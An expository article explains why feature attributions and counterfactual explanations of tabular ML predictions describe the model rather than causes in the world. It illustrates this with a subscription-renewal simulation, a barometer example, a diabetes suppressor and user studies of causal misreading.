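# Telling causes from correlates when explaining a machine-learning prediction

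## What an explanation of a prediction can and cannot say

A predictive model for tabular data is a function that an algorithm fits to a table of past cases. Each row is one case, such as a customer, a loan applicant or a patient. Most columns hold *features*, the input variables, and one holds the *outcome*, the real-world quantity that somebody wants to know in advance. The fitted function takes the features of a new case and returns a *prediction*. For example, the prediction might be a 74% chance that a customer will renew a subscription, whereas the outcome is whether the customer actually renews.

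Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues work through a simulated case of this kind in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. Their table has eight features: the customer's discount, advertising spending on that customer, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the company, sales calls, and the state of the regional economy. They predict renewal with XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Because they wrote the simulation, they know what really affects renewal, unlike an analyst with real data.

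Nobody can read a sum of that many trees and see why one customer scored 74%, so people ask for an explanation. One common kind is an *attribution*, a number for how much a feature contributed to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the inputs. In words, an attribution might be, "Monthly usage added 22 percentage points to this customer's predicted chance of renewing, and the discount took off 8." The other common kind, a *counterfactual explanation*, describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells the applicant, "If your income had been £45,000,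 you would have been offered a loan."

Both sentences sound like advice. A manager who reads the first may decide to stop giving discounts, but the sentence was not meant to show whether that is sensible.

### Three questions

The first question is what changes the model's prediction. An analyst can answer it with only the model, by altering an input, running the model again and comparing the predictions. This requires no records of what customers did and no theory of why they renew. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals do not depend on the causal structure of the world. They compare them to statements about somebody's beliefs, and give the example of a person who trusts another for being a Capricorn. It can be true that this person would withdraw the trust on learning of a different birthday, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

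Which features help to predict the outcome is a separate question, and answering it requires recorded outcomes, preferably for cases held back when fitting the model. One check, permutation importance, shuffles a feature's column and measures how much worse the predictions become. A feature can pass this check without affecting the outcome. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of night-time brightness, which correlates with the tidal range because the phase of the moon affects both. A model could forecast tides fairly well from night-time brightness, although switching on a floodlight would not change the tide. Such a feature remains useful only as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

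Then there is the question of what would change the outcome. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, write the answer for a feature X and an outcome Y as a difference between two averages,

E[Y | do(X = b)] − E[Y | do(X = a)],

where do(X = b) means that someone sets X to the value b from outside. An experiment that assigns X at random can supply this difference. Without one, the analyst has to combine the observed data with assumptions about what affects what, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, stress that these assumptions go beyond anything an analysis of associations requires.

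In the renewal example, the answers for the discount conflict. The model's predicted chance of renewal falls as the discount rises. Customers with large discounts do renew less often, because the sales staff offer the biggest discounts to the customers who seem least interested. A finance team forecasting revenue therefore has good reason to keep the feature. But in the simulation a larger discount slightly *raises* the chance of renewal, so a manager who abolishes discounts because of that "took off 8" will lose some customers.

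Explaining a single case also takes more than evidence of an effect. Wang and colleagues define the effect on an individual as the difference between that individual's outcome with the treatment and without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, because a customer either gets the discount or does not. Even a flawless experiment therefore establishes an average over many customers, and applying that average to one customer requires extra assumptions.

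### Causal graphs

Assumptions about what affects what are easier to inspect in a drawing. A *causal graph* has one node for each variable, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) notes that whether a cause is direct depends on the set of variables. If the analyst adds a variable through which the whole effect of A on B passes, A changes from a *direct cause* of B to an *indirect cause*. An analyst who leaves out an arrow is also asserting that no direct effect exists.

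A *confounder* is a variable that affects both a feature and the outcome, and so makes them correlate. In Wang and colleagues' example of a job-training programme, the confounder is motivation. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so comparing participants with everybody else overstates the programme's effect. Among the subscribers, the confounder is how much a customer needs the product, which influences both the discount offered and the decision to renew but is not in the table. This kind of link is a *spurious association*, a statistical association between a feature and the outcome that does not come from the feature affecting the outcome.

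A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. In the simulation, sales calls lead to more interactions with the company, which make renewal more likely. An analyst who compares only customers with equal numbers of interactions will miss the part of the calls' effect that comes through interactions.

The least intuitive of these positions is the *collider*, a variable that two others affect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified equation, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 fits either a diabetic patient who ate nothing or a patient without diabetes who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. Among patients with that reading, those who ate more are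 therefore less likely to be diabetic. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are unrelated across all patients and become associated only when the glucose reading is held fixed. A model that receives both carbohydrate and glucose will use this association to predict diabetes, and a careless reader of the attributions could conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

A feature may cause the outcome, result from it, or share a hidden cause with it, and fitting a model does not show which. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model can use the association equally well in all three cases. Attribution methods work on the fitted model, so they can't distinguish the cases either.

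### A barometer and a storm

An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Richard Jeffrey illustrates the difference between observing and intervening. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on a storm. The graph has two arrows, both starting at pressure: reading ← pressure → storm.

Suppose that pressure is low on 20% of days. Storms follow on 70% of low-pressure days and on 5% of other days. The barometer reads correctly 95% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the weather. Over a thousand days the expected counts are:

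| Pressure | Reading | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 190 | 133 |
| Low | Normal | 10 | 7 |
| Normal | Low | 40 | 2 |
| Normal | Normal | 760 | 38 |

The reading is low on 190 + 40 = 230 days, and a storm follows on 133 + 2 = 135 of them. Hence

P(storm | reading low) = 135 / 230 ≈ 0.59.

After a normal reading, the figure is 45 / 770, or about 0.06. A model that uses only the barometer reading can do no better than return these two numbers, and it would be useful.

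Now somebody opens the case and pins the needle at "low". Observing a low reading is informative because the reading arises in the normal way, from the pressure, so it carries news about the pressure and about whatever else the pressure brings. Pinning the needle overrides that process. In the graph, intervening on a variable means deleting every arrow that points into it, which here removes the arrow from pressure to reading and leaves the one from pressure to storm. Low pressure still occurs on 20% of days. The formula that Wang and colleagues give for such a graph averages the storm rates at each pressure, weighted by how often each pressure occurs:

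P(storm | do(reading low))
= P(pressure low) × P(storm | pressure low, reading low) + P(pressure normal) × P(storm | pressure normal, reading low)
= 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05
= 0.18.

This is the overall frequency of storms, 180 days in a thousand, and pinning the needle at "normal" also gives 0.18. The two calculations use the same storm rates and differ only in the weights. Pressure is low on 190 of the 230 days (83%) when a low reading occurs on its own, but on only 20% of days when someone imposes one. With the needle pinned at "low", the model predicts a 59% chance of a storm every day, though storms still occur on 18% of days.

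The table cannot establish this by itself, because the thousand days also exactly fit a rival graph, reading → pressure → storm, in which the needle drives the atmosphere. Wang and colleagues call graphs like these two *Markov equivalent*, since both imply that the reading carries no further information about the storm once the pressure is known. Under the rival graph, though, pinning the needle at "low" would raise the probability of a storm to 0.59. We can rule that graph out because we know how barometers work, but that knowledge is not in the data. The direction of each arrow is obvious for a barometer, but somebody has to argue for it when the variables are discounts, sales calls and monthly usage.

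### Causes of the prediction and causes of the outcome

The phrase "direct cause" can mislead here because it could refer to causes within the algorithm or in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. Normally a feature and its input have the same value. The inputs cause the algorithm's output however the true features are related in the world, and an analyst needs no other causal knowledge to work out how the output responds to a change of input.

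The barometer reading is therefore a direct cause of the prediction in the graph of the computation, but it is not a cause of the storm in the graph of the weather. Pressure is a direct cause of the storm but is not one of the model's inputs. If someone could force the pressure down, storms would follow on 70% of days, and the average prediction would also rise, to about 0.56, because the barometer would usually register the change. Pressure is thus an indirect cause of the prediction, through the barometer reading.

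The loan applicant's case has the same ambiguity. Typing a higher income into the form changes only the input, whereas earning more changes the person's circumstances, which then changes the form and possibly the chance of repaying the loan. "If your income had been £45,000" could mean either, but the bank's model can show only how its prediction changes once the number is on the form.

### The Shapley value

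Most attributions for tabular models are based on the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for cooperative games. In these games, several players earn a reward together and must divide it fairly, but each player's contribution depends on who else has already joined. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add. In machine learning, the features are the players, and *SHAP* is the widely used method and software for computing their values.

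Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ stand for the prediction when only the features in a subset $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the earlier features and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the later ones. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) write the same quantity as a plain average over orders. They reveal the features one at a time, note how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ appears, and average that change over every order (40,320 orders for eight features).

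Suppose a renewal model with two features predicts 60% when it has no information about the customer, 50% given the discount alone, 80% given monthly usage alone and 74% given both. If the discount comes first, it moves the prediction by −10 points, and usage then adds 24. If usage comes first, it adds 20, and the discount then takes off 6. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −8 for the discount and +22 for usage. They add up to 14 points, the difference between 60% and 74%, because Shapley values always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

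The formula does not specify $v(S)$. A fitted model needs a value in every column, so someone must choose a replacement for each missing feature, and different choices can give different attributions for the same prediction.

The barometer model has only one feature, so there is only one order to consider. A low reading raises the prediction from the average of 0.18 to 0.59, and the whole difference, +0.41, is attributed to the reading. That number correctly describes how the reading changes the model's prediction, but the reading itself has no effect on storms.

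A feature can also receive little importance despite having a large effect on the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues simulated data from five small graphs and compared SHAP importance with the true effect of each feature. A direct cause and a mediator scored high, and both affected the outcome. An effect of the outcome and a collider also scored high, although neither influenced the outcome. A confounded feature scored low because the confounder was also an input to the model. A cause that acted only through a mediator scored low too, because the mediator was also an input and already contained all the cause's information about the outcome. Changing that cause would still have had a large effect on the outcome.

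## How users read causes into explanations

The manager who abolishes discounts after reading "took off 8" has mistaken a statement about the model for a statement about customers. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments to test whether lay people make this mistake when they read counterfactual explanations. They chose salaries because most people already have ideas about what affects pay.

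### Salaries and office plants

In the first experiment, 93 online participants imagined that a friend called Tom had asked them how to increase his salary. They considered nine factors. An advanced degree and the sector Tom works in could plausibly affect his pay, whereas an office plant or a smart watch probably could not. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing.

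Tešić and Hahn randomly split the participants into three groups. The control group read nothing about AI. The prediction group read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000, a threshold close to the UK median. The explanation group read the same prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For the office plant, they read that the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one.

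For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected employees with that factor to earn more, and how confident they were. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor "with the hope of increasing his salary". Where the cost might have deterred them from recommending it, they had to assume that Tom could afford it.

The explanation group was readier to recommend that Tom acquire these factors than the prediction or control group was (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction and control groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.74). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike. Learning that an AI system used the factors changed how strongly people expected employees with them to earn more (p = 0.03), but the counterfactual explanations made no further detectable difference to that expectation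 (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn conclude from this contrast that the explanations changed beliefs about causes, and not just about predictive value.

The effect was small. Its eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that goes with group membership, was 0.03, and Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment underpowered, meaning too small to detect such an effect reliably. The p-values also look more impressive than they should. They come from follow-up comparisons to a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings and summarises the differences between groups in a number H, here 27. For three groups and n observations, the usual conversion is

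$$\eta^2 = \frac{H-2}{n-3}.$$

This gives 0.03 if n is 837, the number of ratings (93 people times nine factors), but 0.28 if n is 93. The test seems to have treated each person's nine ratings as independent observations. Someone who recommends things freely will probably do so for several factors, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

Explanations had no detectable effect on recommendations about the degree and the sector (p = 0.12). People in the control group already recommended these strongly, and the scale stopped at 100, which left little room for an increase. The effect came from the other seven factors, which people would otherwise have been reluctant to recommend.

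Tešić and Hahn inferred causal belief from participants' recommendations instead of asking them whether a plant raises salaries. A participant could have recommended a plant because it can do no harm, or because the explanation was the only evidence available. Tešić and Hahn also made up the factors and the explanations instead of taking them from a fitted model. A real model would be unlikely to change its prediction in response to each of nine such factors alone.

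### Why "if" suggests a cause

People commonly work out what made a difference by considering what would have happened if something had been different. Tešić and Hahn describe earlier research about a runner who sprains an ankle, takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and loses the race. People blamed the painkiller for the loss when they knew of an alternative without this side effect, but blamed it less when the alternative would also have tired the runner.

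A counterfactual explanation such as "the AI system would have predicted higher earnings for Tom if he had owned an office plant" is a correct causal statement, since changing the input does change the prediction. Readers go wrong only by overlooking the words "the AI system would have predicted" and concluding that Tom would have earned more if he had owned an office plant.

Thinking through an alternative takes effort, but it can help people understand a decision. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) mention eye-tracking research in which people who heard a counterfactual looked at several pictures on a screen, while those who heard a plain causal statement looked at only one. Warren and colleagues tested both kinds of sentence on 127 people, who predicted whether an app would judge somebody to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 practice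 cases, one group read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank four units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the "because" group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003). The gain is modest, given that guessing would produce about 50%. People also found the counterfactuals more satisfying than the "because" sentences, and trusted the app more after reading them.

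The app calculated blood alcohol with a standard formula, using the number of drinks, the drinking time, body weight, gender and whether the stomach was full. All five affect the outcome, so participants who read the explanations causally were right, and Warren and colleagues could not have detected false causal beliefs. Their result is a reason not to give up counterfactuals altogether, because the wording that may persuade Tom to buy an office plant is useful when the features are causes. But a user who sees only the explanation can't tell whether they are.

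### A note about correlation

In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn tried a warning. They recruited 271 new participants, used the same factors and questions, and showed about half of each group a note, first on a separate page and again before the questions. The prediction group's note began "AI systems learn correlations in data" and explained that a factor may correlate with a higher salary without causing it. The explanation group's note also pointed out that the explanations were about these correlations, "and not about which factors are actually causing higher salary". The control group's note made the general point that correlation does not imply causation.

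The preprint by Tešić and Hahn lists the p-values for each pair of groups. Those for participants who saw no note are:

| Groups compared | Expectation, first experiment | Expectation, second experiment | Recommendation, first experiment | Recommendation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.74 | < 0.001 |
| Prediction and explanation | 0.36 | 0.31 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
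| Control and explanation | 0.002 | ≤ 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The main result held, though the difference between the prediction and explanation groups was less clear than before. This time, a prediction without an explanation also made people more willing to recommend action.

The note weakened the explanation group's recommendations (p = 0.01) but had no detectable effect on the other two groups. With the note, the explanation group no longer differed detectably from the prediction group, but it still recommended action more strongly than control participants who had read their own note (p = 0.002). The warning seems to have removed the added effect of the counterfactuals, but people still gave a factor some weight simply because an AI system used it.

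Tešić and Hahn analysed these ratings with the same kind of test, so p-values such as 0.01 and 0.02 could easily lose significance in an analysis that accounted for each person giving nine ratings. Participants also read the warning immediately before every set of questions, so a warning that users see only once, at the bottom of a report, may well have less effect.

### Prior beliefs at an employment service

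SHAP values list contributions and contain no "if" statement, so these results may not apply to them. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied SHAP in use at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there must assess each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment, defined as a year or more of involuntary unemployment. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres received an XGBoost model's predictions as a probability and as a low, medium or high risk.

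At three of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw a list of six features chosen by SHAP value. For a high-risk prediction, the list showed the six features that had raised it most. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw no list. Counsellors in both groups could keep the model's assessment or replace it with their own, and the researchers later checked who had remained unemployed.

Wan and colleagues searched the records of the centres without SHAP for a feature on which the counsellors and the model disagreed. Other things being equal, the model tended to predict a higher risk for people with a college education, but counsellors tended to lower its assessment of their risk. The researchers inferred that counsellors shared a belief that college education protects against long-term unemployment, although they had not asked the counsellors.

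They then analysed 5,728 cases in which the model predicted high risk. When college education was not among the six listed features, final assessments at the SHAP centres were correct 3.5 percentage points less often than at the other centres, after adjusting for risk score and time of year. When it was listed, or would have been at a centre without SHAP, the gap was 10.4 points wider (standard error 3.0), for a total of about 14 points.

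Wan and colleagues blame *causal overattribution*. On their account, a counsellor who reads that college education raised the risk notices that this conflicts with an earlier belief and concentrates on that feature. The counsellor gives it too much causal weight and neglects other features that matter. This is plausible, but they did not measure attention or beliefs about causes. A simpler possibility is that counsellors saw a reason they thought was wrong, trusted the prediction less and overrode it, without changing their minds about what causes unemployment.

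Most of the lost accuracy came from cases in which counsellors changed the model's assessment. This evidence is inconclusive because counsellors decide whether to change an assessment in response to the explanation. The changed cases at the SHAP centres may therefore have involved different kinds of job seeker from those elsewhere.

The random assignment was also less informative than 5,728 cases might suggest, because Wan and colleagues randomised centres, not counsellors or job seekers. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if the actual choice produced the largest difference of the 20, the opposite choice would produce an equally large difference with the sign reversed, so a two-sided test based on the random assignment alone could not give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. Wan and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the 10.4 points and do not mention adjusting for the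 grouping of cases within centres.

The 10.4 points come from comparing cases with and without college education on the list, so a centre whose counsellors were worse at every kind of case would not produce this result. A local difference that affected only graduates could, and the trial ran into the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have hit graduate jobs harder in some places than in others. The experiment gives reason to suspect that SHAP can make decisions worse when a listed feature contradicts what users believe. It is weak evidence about the size of the loss and not direct evidence about causal beliefs.

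Prior beliefs seem to matter in both settings. People who read that a degree would have changed Tom's prediction already agreed, so the explanation added little. Hardly anyone had reason to believe that office plants matter, or strong reason to doubt it, and recommendations rose. The counsellors had experience that contradicted the explanation, and they apparently disputed it. Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as large an effect in fields that people know less about, but they tested only salaries.

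### Experts and invented causes

Training in machine learning doesn't reliably stop people from inventing causes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted high incomes from US census data, using either SHAP or a simpler model with one curve for each feature. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed that something was wrong. Another remarked that being 38 seemed to have the greatest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

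Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. One of them approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they "are more likely to inherit assets". That may be true, but the chart contained no information about inheritance. The respondent had seen an association and supplied a cause for it. Another was more suspicious of marital status as the top predictor and asked, "Should we approve loans to married people and not single people".

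About half of the survey respondents saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but rated the explanations about as reasonable as the others did. One worked the scrambled features into a story about education, marriage and full-time work that "makes actual sense". If people can do this with the wrong labels, the plausibility of a story about an attribution is poor evidence that it is true. Kaur and colleagues did not count how many respondents made causal claims, so the quotations show that people read causes into explanations but not how often.

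Some experts are more careful. Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, interviewed eight specialists in business processes, four of whom also knew machine learning. The researchers showed the specialists SHAP plots and predictions about cases still in progress, such as whether a patient with a fracture would recover quickly. They then asked what the specialists would do, for example whether they would recommend rehabilitation. The four who knew machine learning found the plots easier to understand but were more reluctant to make specific recommendations, because they felt the plots mainly showed correlations. The others found it easier to decide what to recommend.

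With four people in each group, the difference could be due to individual temperament. The interviewers' question also encouraged a causal reading, since recommending rehabilitation from a plot makes sense only if you assume that rehabilitation affects recovery. One plot had "correlation" on its axis, but a specialist without machine-learning experience asked, "correlation with respect to what?" Such a reader may not understand a warning like Tešić and Hahn's.

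### Easy explanations and confident mistakes

Readers also draw unsupported conclusions about the model itself. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people explanations of models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases. Participants judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. One explanation was a bar chart that ranked features by their overall importance to the model. The chart did not show whether each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, so it did not support the inference that a higher body mass index would raise it.

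Participants correctly judged 68% of the statements about what the explanation showed when it was the bar chart, and 53% when it was a counterfactual. For statements that went beyond the explanation, participants recognised that they could not infer the answer in 39% of cases with counterfactuals, and significantly less often with the bar chart. Even 39% is only a little better than choosing at random among the three answers. With the bar chart, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't draw one. Xuan and colleagues found the same overconfidence when they showed people the structure of the whole model, but no significant difference in confidence with counterfactuals.

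Counterfactuals therefore misled fewer people about the model, even though Tešić and Hahn's participants drew causal advice from them. The two findings are compatible because someone may understand exactly how an input changes the prediction and still wrongly assume that the real feature changes the outcome in the same way.

To test whether feature attributions change people's causal beliefs, researchers would have to ask people what they think would change the outcome, and compare those who had seen attributions with those who had not. Wan and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues, and Rizzi and colleagues all used SHAP, but none did this. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) did not do it either in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. They tested 546 people on charts of SHAP values for predicted house prices to see which type people read most accurately, and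 found that plain bar charts worked as well as more elaborate waterfall plots. One type of question asked for two features' "combined effect on the house price", and the correct answer was the sum of their SHAP values. A participant could have answered every such question correctly while believing that SHAP values measure effects on real house prices.

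## Why a feature predicts an outcome it does not cause

Some features in a house-price model do affect real prices, so a reader who takes SHAP values for causal effects will be right about some features. But SHAP values do not show which ones. To find out, an analyst has to ask why each feature is associated with the price, or why it appears to be.

A *pseudo-correlation* is any apparent link between a feature and the outcome in an explanation that does not come from the feature acting on the outcome. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, use the word more narrowly. They class confounding, reverse causation and selection as real associations, and keep "pseudo-correlation" for features that look important in an explanation without having any real association with the outcome. The broader sense suits someone who has to give advice, since acting on a confounded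 feature can waste as much money as acting on noise. The main sources are:

| Source | Causal graph | What an explanation may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured confounder | discount ← product need → renewal | Discounts drive customers away |
| Measured confounder and redundant feature | ad spend ← monthly usage → renewal | Advertising makes customers renew |
| Reverse causation | diabetes → glucose reading | Lowering the reading cures diabetes |
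| Leakage | sepsis → antibiotics | Antibiotics bring on sepsis |
| Suppressor | carbohydrate → glucose reading ← diabetes | A large breakfast protects against diabetes |
| Selection | support call → record kept ← renewal | Calling support makes customers leave |
| Past treatment | asthma → intensive care → survival | Asthma protects people with pneumonia |
| Chance | no path between feature and outcome | Anything |

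### Confounders outside the table

Dillon and colleagues generated 10,000 customers with a program that computes each variable from the ones that affect it. Before fitting the model, they removed two variables to stand for things a company does not measure. One is *product need*, the confounder behind the discounts, and the other is the number of bugs the customer ran into. The program contains these arrows:

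| Variable | Has arrows from |
|---|---|
| Product need (hidden) | Sales calls |
| Interactions | Sales calls |
| Monthly usage | Product need |
| Discount | Product need |
| Bugs faced (hidden) | Monthly usage |
| Bugs reported | Bugs faced, product need |
| Ad spend | Monthly usage, last upgrade |
| Renewal | Product need, monthly usage, discount, bugs faced, sales calls, interactions, last upgrade, economy |

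On average, the discount, ad spend and reported bugs have the largest SHAP values. The discount appears to reduce renewal, although it slightly increases it. Predicted renewal rises with ad spend and with the number of bugs reported. To find the true effects, Dillon and colleagues set each feature to a series of values inside the program and let everything that depends on it change accordingly. Neither ad spend nor reporting a bug had any effect on renewal. All three features would therefore mislead a manager deciding what to change. Sarpong and Commey note that published applied papers have nonetheless used attributions to claim that one feature matters more than another for the phenomenon itself.

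The program's formulas show why the discount looks harmful. A customer one unit below zero on the product-need scale gets an average discount of 31%, and a customer one unit above zero gets 19%. If both customers would otherwise have an even chance of renewing, need alone lowers the chance to 22% for the first and raises it to 78% for the second. The largest possible discount, 50%, would raise an even chance only to 54%. The model has no column for need, so it uses the discount as a sign of low need, and this association outweighs the discount's small benefit.

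Reported bugs are a sign of high need. In the program, a customer who runs into a single bug reports it only if their need is above zero. Running into bugs makes renewal less likely, but 72 bugs would be needed to offset the effect of one extra unit of need.

No calculation on the eight columns can reveal a confounder that isn't among them. In Dillon and colleagues' story, the analyst thinks the sign on the discount feature is odd and asks business partners, who explain how the sales staff choose which customers to offer discounts. For any feature, an analyst can ask who or what sets its value, and, if a person sets it, what they knew about the case that is missing from the table. Waiting for an odd sign before asking is risky. If the sales staff had given the biggest discounts to the keenest customers, the same kind of confounding would have exaggerated the benefit of discounts, and probably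 nobody would have been surprised.

### Redundant features and regularisation

Ad spend looks useful for a different reason, and the table contains everything needed to explain it. For nine customers in ten, the program sets ad spend to between 90% and 99% of monthly usage. It adds 1 if the customer's last upgrade was less than two units of time ago, and another 1 if it was less than one. Heavy usage and a recent upgrade both make renewal more likely, so ad spend carries information about two causes of renewal.

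XGBoost uses *regularisation*, meaning it favours simple models over complicated ones that fit the training data slightly better. In this example, each tree can split the customers only twice in succession. Splitting on ad spend at 1 separates out the recent upgraders, and splitting on it at a lower value separates heavy users from light ones. The model can therefore use ad spend in place of the two causes with little loss of accuracy, and the fitting procedure does not penalise choosing a feature that has no effect on the outcome. The explanation then credits ad spend with the effects of usage and upgrades. Dillon and colleagues point out that nobody would find this suspicious, because people expect advertising to work. The company might discover the mistake only after paying for more advertisements.

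The SHAP software can draw a *redundancy clustering* beside its bar chart. This tree diagram joins two features early if they contain much the same information about the outcome. Ad spend joins with monthly usage and last upgrade, which is a reason to check whether it has any effect apart from them. Double machine learning, a method for estimating effects after adjusting for other columns, gave no evidence of one (p = 0.85).

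The clustering cannot reveal product need because it compares only measured features. The discount, reported bugs and the economy all appear fairly independent of the other features, yet the model's curve for the economy is close to the true effect while its curve for the discount slopes the wrong way. Apparent independence is therefore evidence only against confounding by measured features. Features that join early in the diagram may still both affect the outcome. For example, sales calls and interactions join early, and both affect renewal, with interactions mediating the effect of the calls. SHAP understates the effect of the calls because the model assigns most of it to interactions.

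### Effects of the outcome

In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, the disease raises the glucose reading. In a model that predicts diabetes, a high reading will get a large positive attribution, just as a cause might. Lowering the reading would lower the prediction but leave the patient diabetic. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that treating a symptom may change a model's output without affecting the condition behind it.

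The natural check is whether the feature had its value before the outcome occurred, but dates in the data can mislead. A medical table usually gives the date a disease was diagnosed, and by then the disease may have been affecting the patient's weight, habits and test results for years.

Some effects of the outcome get into the data only because of how the table was assembled. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, call this an *information leak*, meaning that the training data contain information that will not be available when people use the model. One of their examples is antibiotics in a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors start antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so including the prescription in the table partly reveals the outcome.

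A leak can also come from how a project assembles its data, without involving an effect of the outcome. If an analyst cuts the records of sepsis patients at the onset of sepsis but keeps everyone else's up to discharge, a long time since admission predicts that a patient will not develop sepsis. Or a project may collect mostly sick patients from one source and mostly healthy ones from another, and number them in that order, so that a low patient number predicts disease. The project has then made the patients' source a confounder.

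A leak often shows up as an implausible column near the top of the ranking, together with accuracy that seems too good for the problem. To check for leaks, the analyst can record when each value became available and remove every column that came after the moment of prediction. Some legitimate columns pass this check but still produce predictions too late to be of much use. Lasko and colleagues mention fever and a fast heart rate, which may precede the official sepsis label but appear when the condition is already obvious to a doctor.

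### Suppressors

A *suppressor* is a feature that improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature, though it may be unrelated to the outcome itself. Carbohydrate intake plays this part in the diabetes example. In symbols, Martin and Haufe's equation for the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. They assume that 15% of patients have diabetes and that C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, independently of Y. For a known breakfast, readings centre on 85 + 0.4C without diabetes and on a value 40 higher with it. Bayes' rule then gives

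$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid G,C)}{P(Y=0\mid G,C)} = \ln\frac{0.15}{0.85} + 0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 105).$$

If a patient has a reading of 125 and ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the right-hand side is −1.73 + 4.8, or about 3.07, and the probability of diabetes is 0.96. If the patient ate 100 units, the right-hand side is −1.73 − 8, or −9.73, and the probability is below 0.001. A doctor who does not know what the patient ate should put the probability at only 0.07, because an average breakfast would explain most of the high reading.

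Let v(S) be the probability of diabetes given the features in S, and consider the patient who ate 20 units. With neither feature known, the probability is 15.0%. Learning the carbohydrate intake first leaves it at 15.0%, and the glucose reading then raises it to 95.5%. Learning the glucose reading first lowers it to 7.3%, and the carbohydrate intake then raises it by 88.2 points. Averaging over the two orders attributes 36 points to the glucose reading and 44 to the carbohydrate intake. The light breakfast therefore gets more credit than the blood test, although breakfast has no connection with diabetes.

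When a feature does have a connection to the outcome, the same mechanism can reverse the sign of its Shapley value. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, as in reality. But when the model also receives two blood-sugar measurements, each affected by both body mass and diabetes, high values of body mass index get negative Shapley values. Martin and Haufe propose a variant called cc-Shapley, which uses the causal graph to remove this bias.

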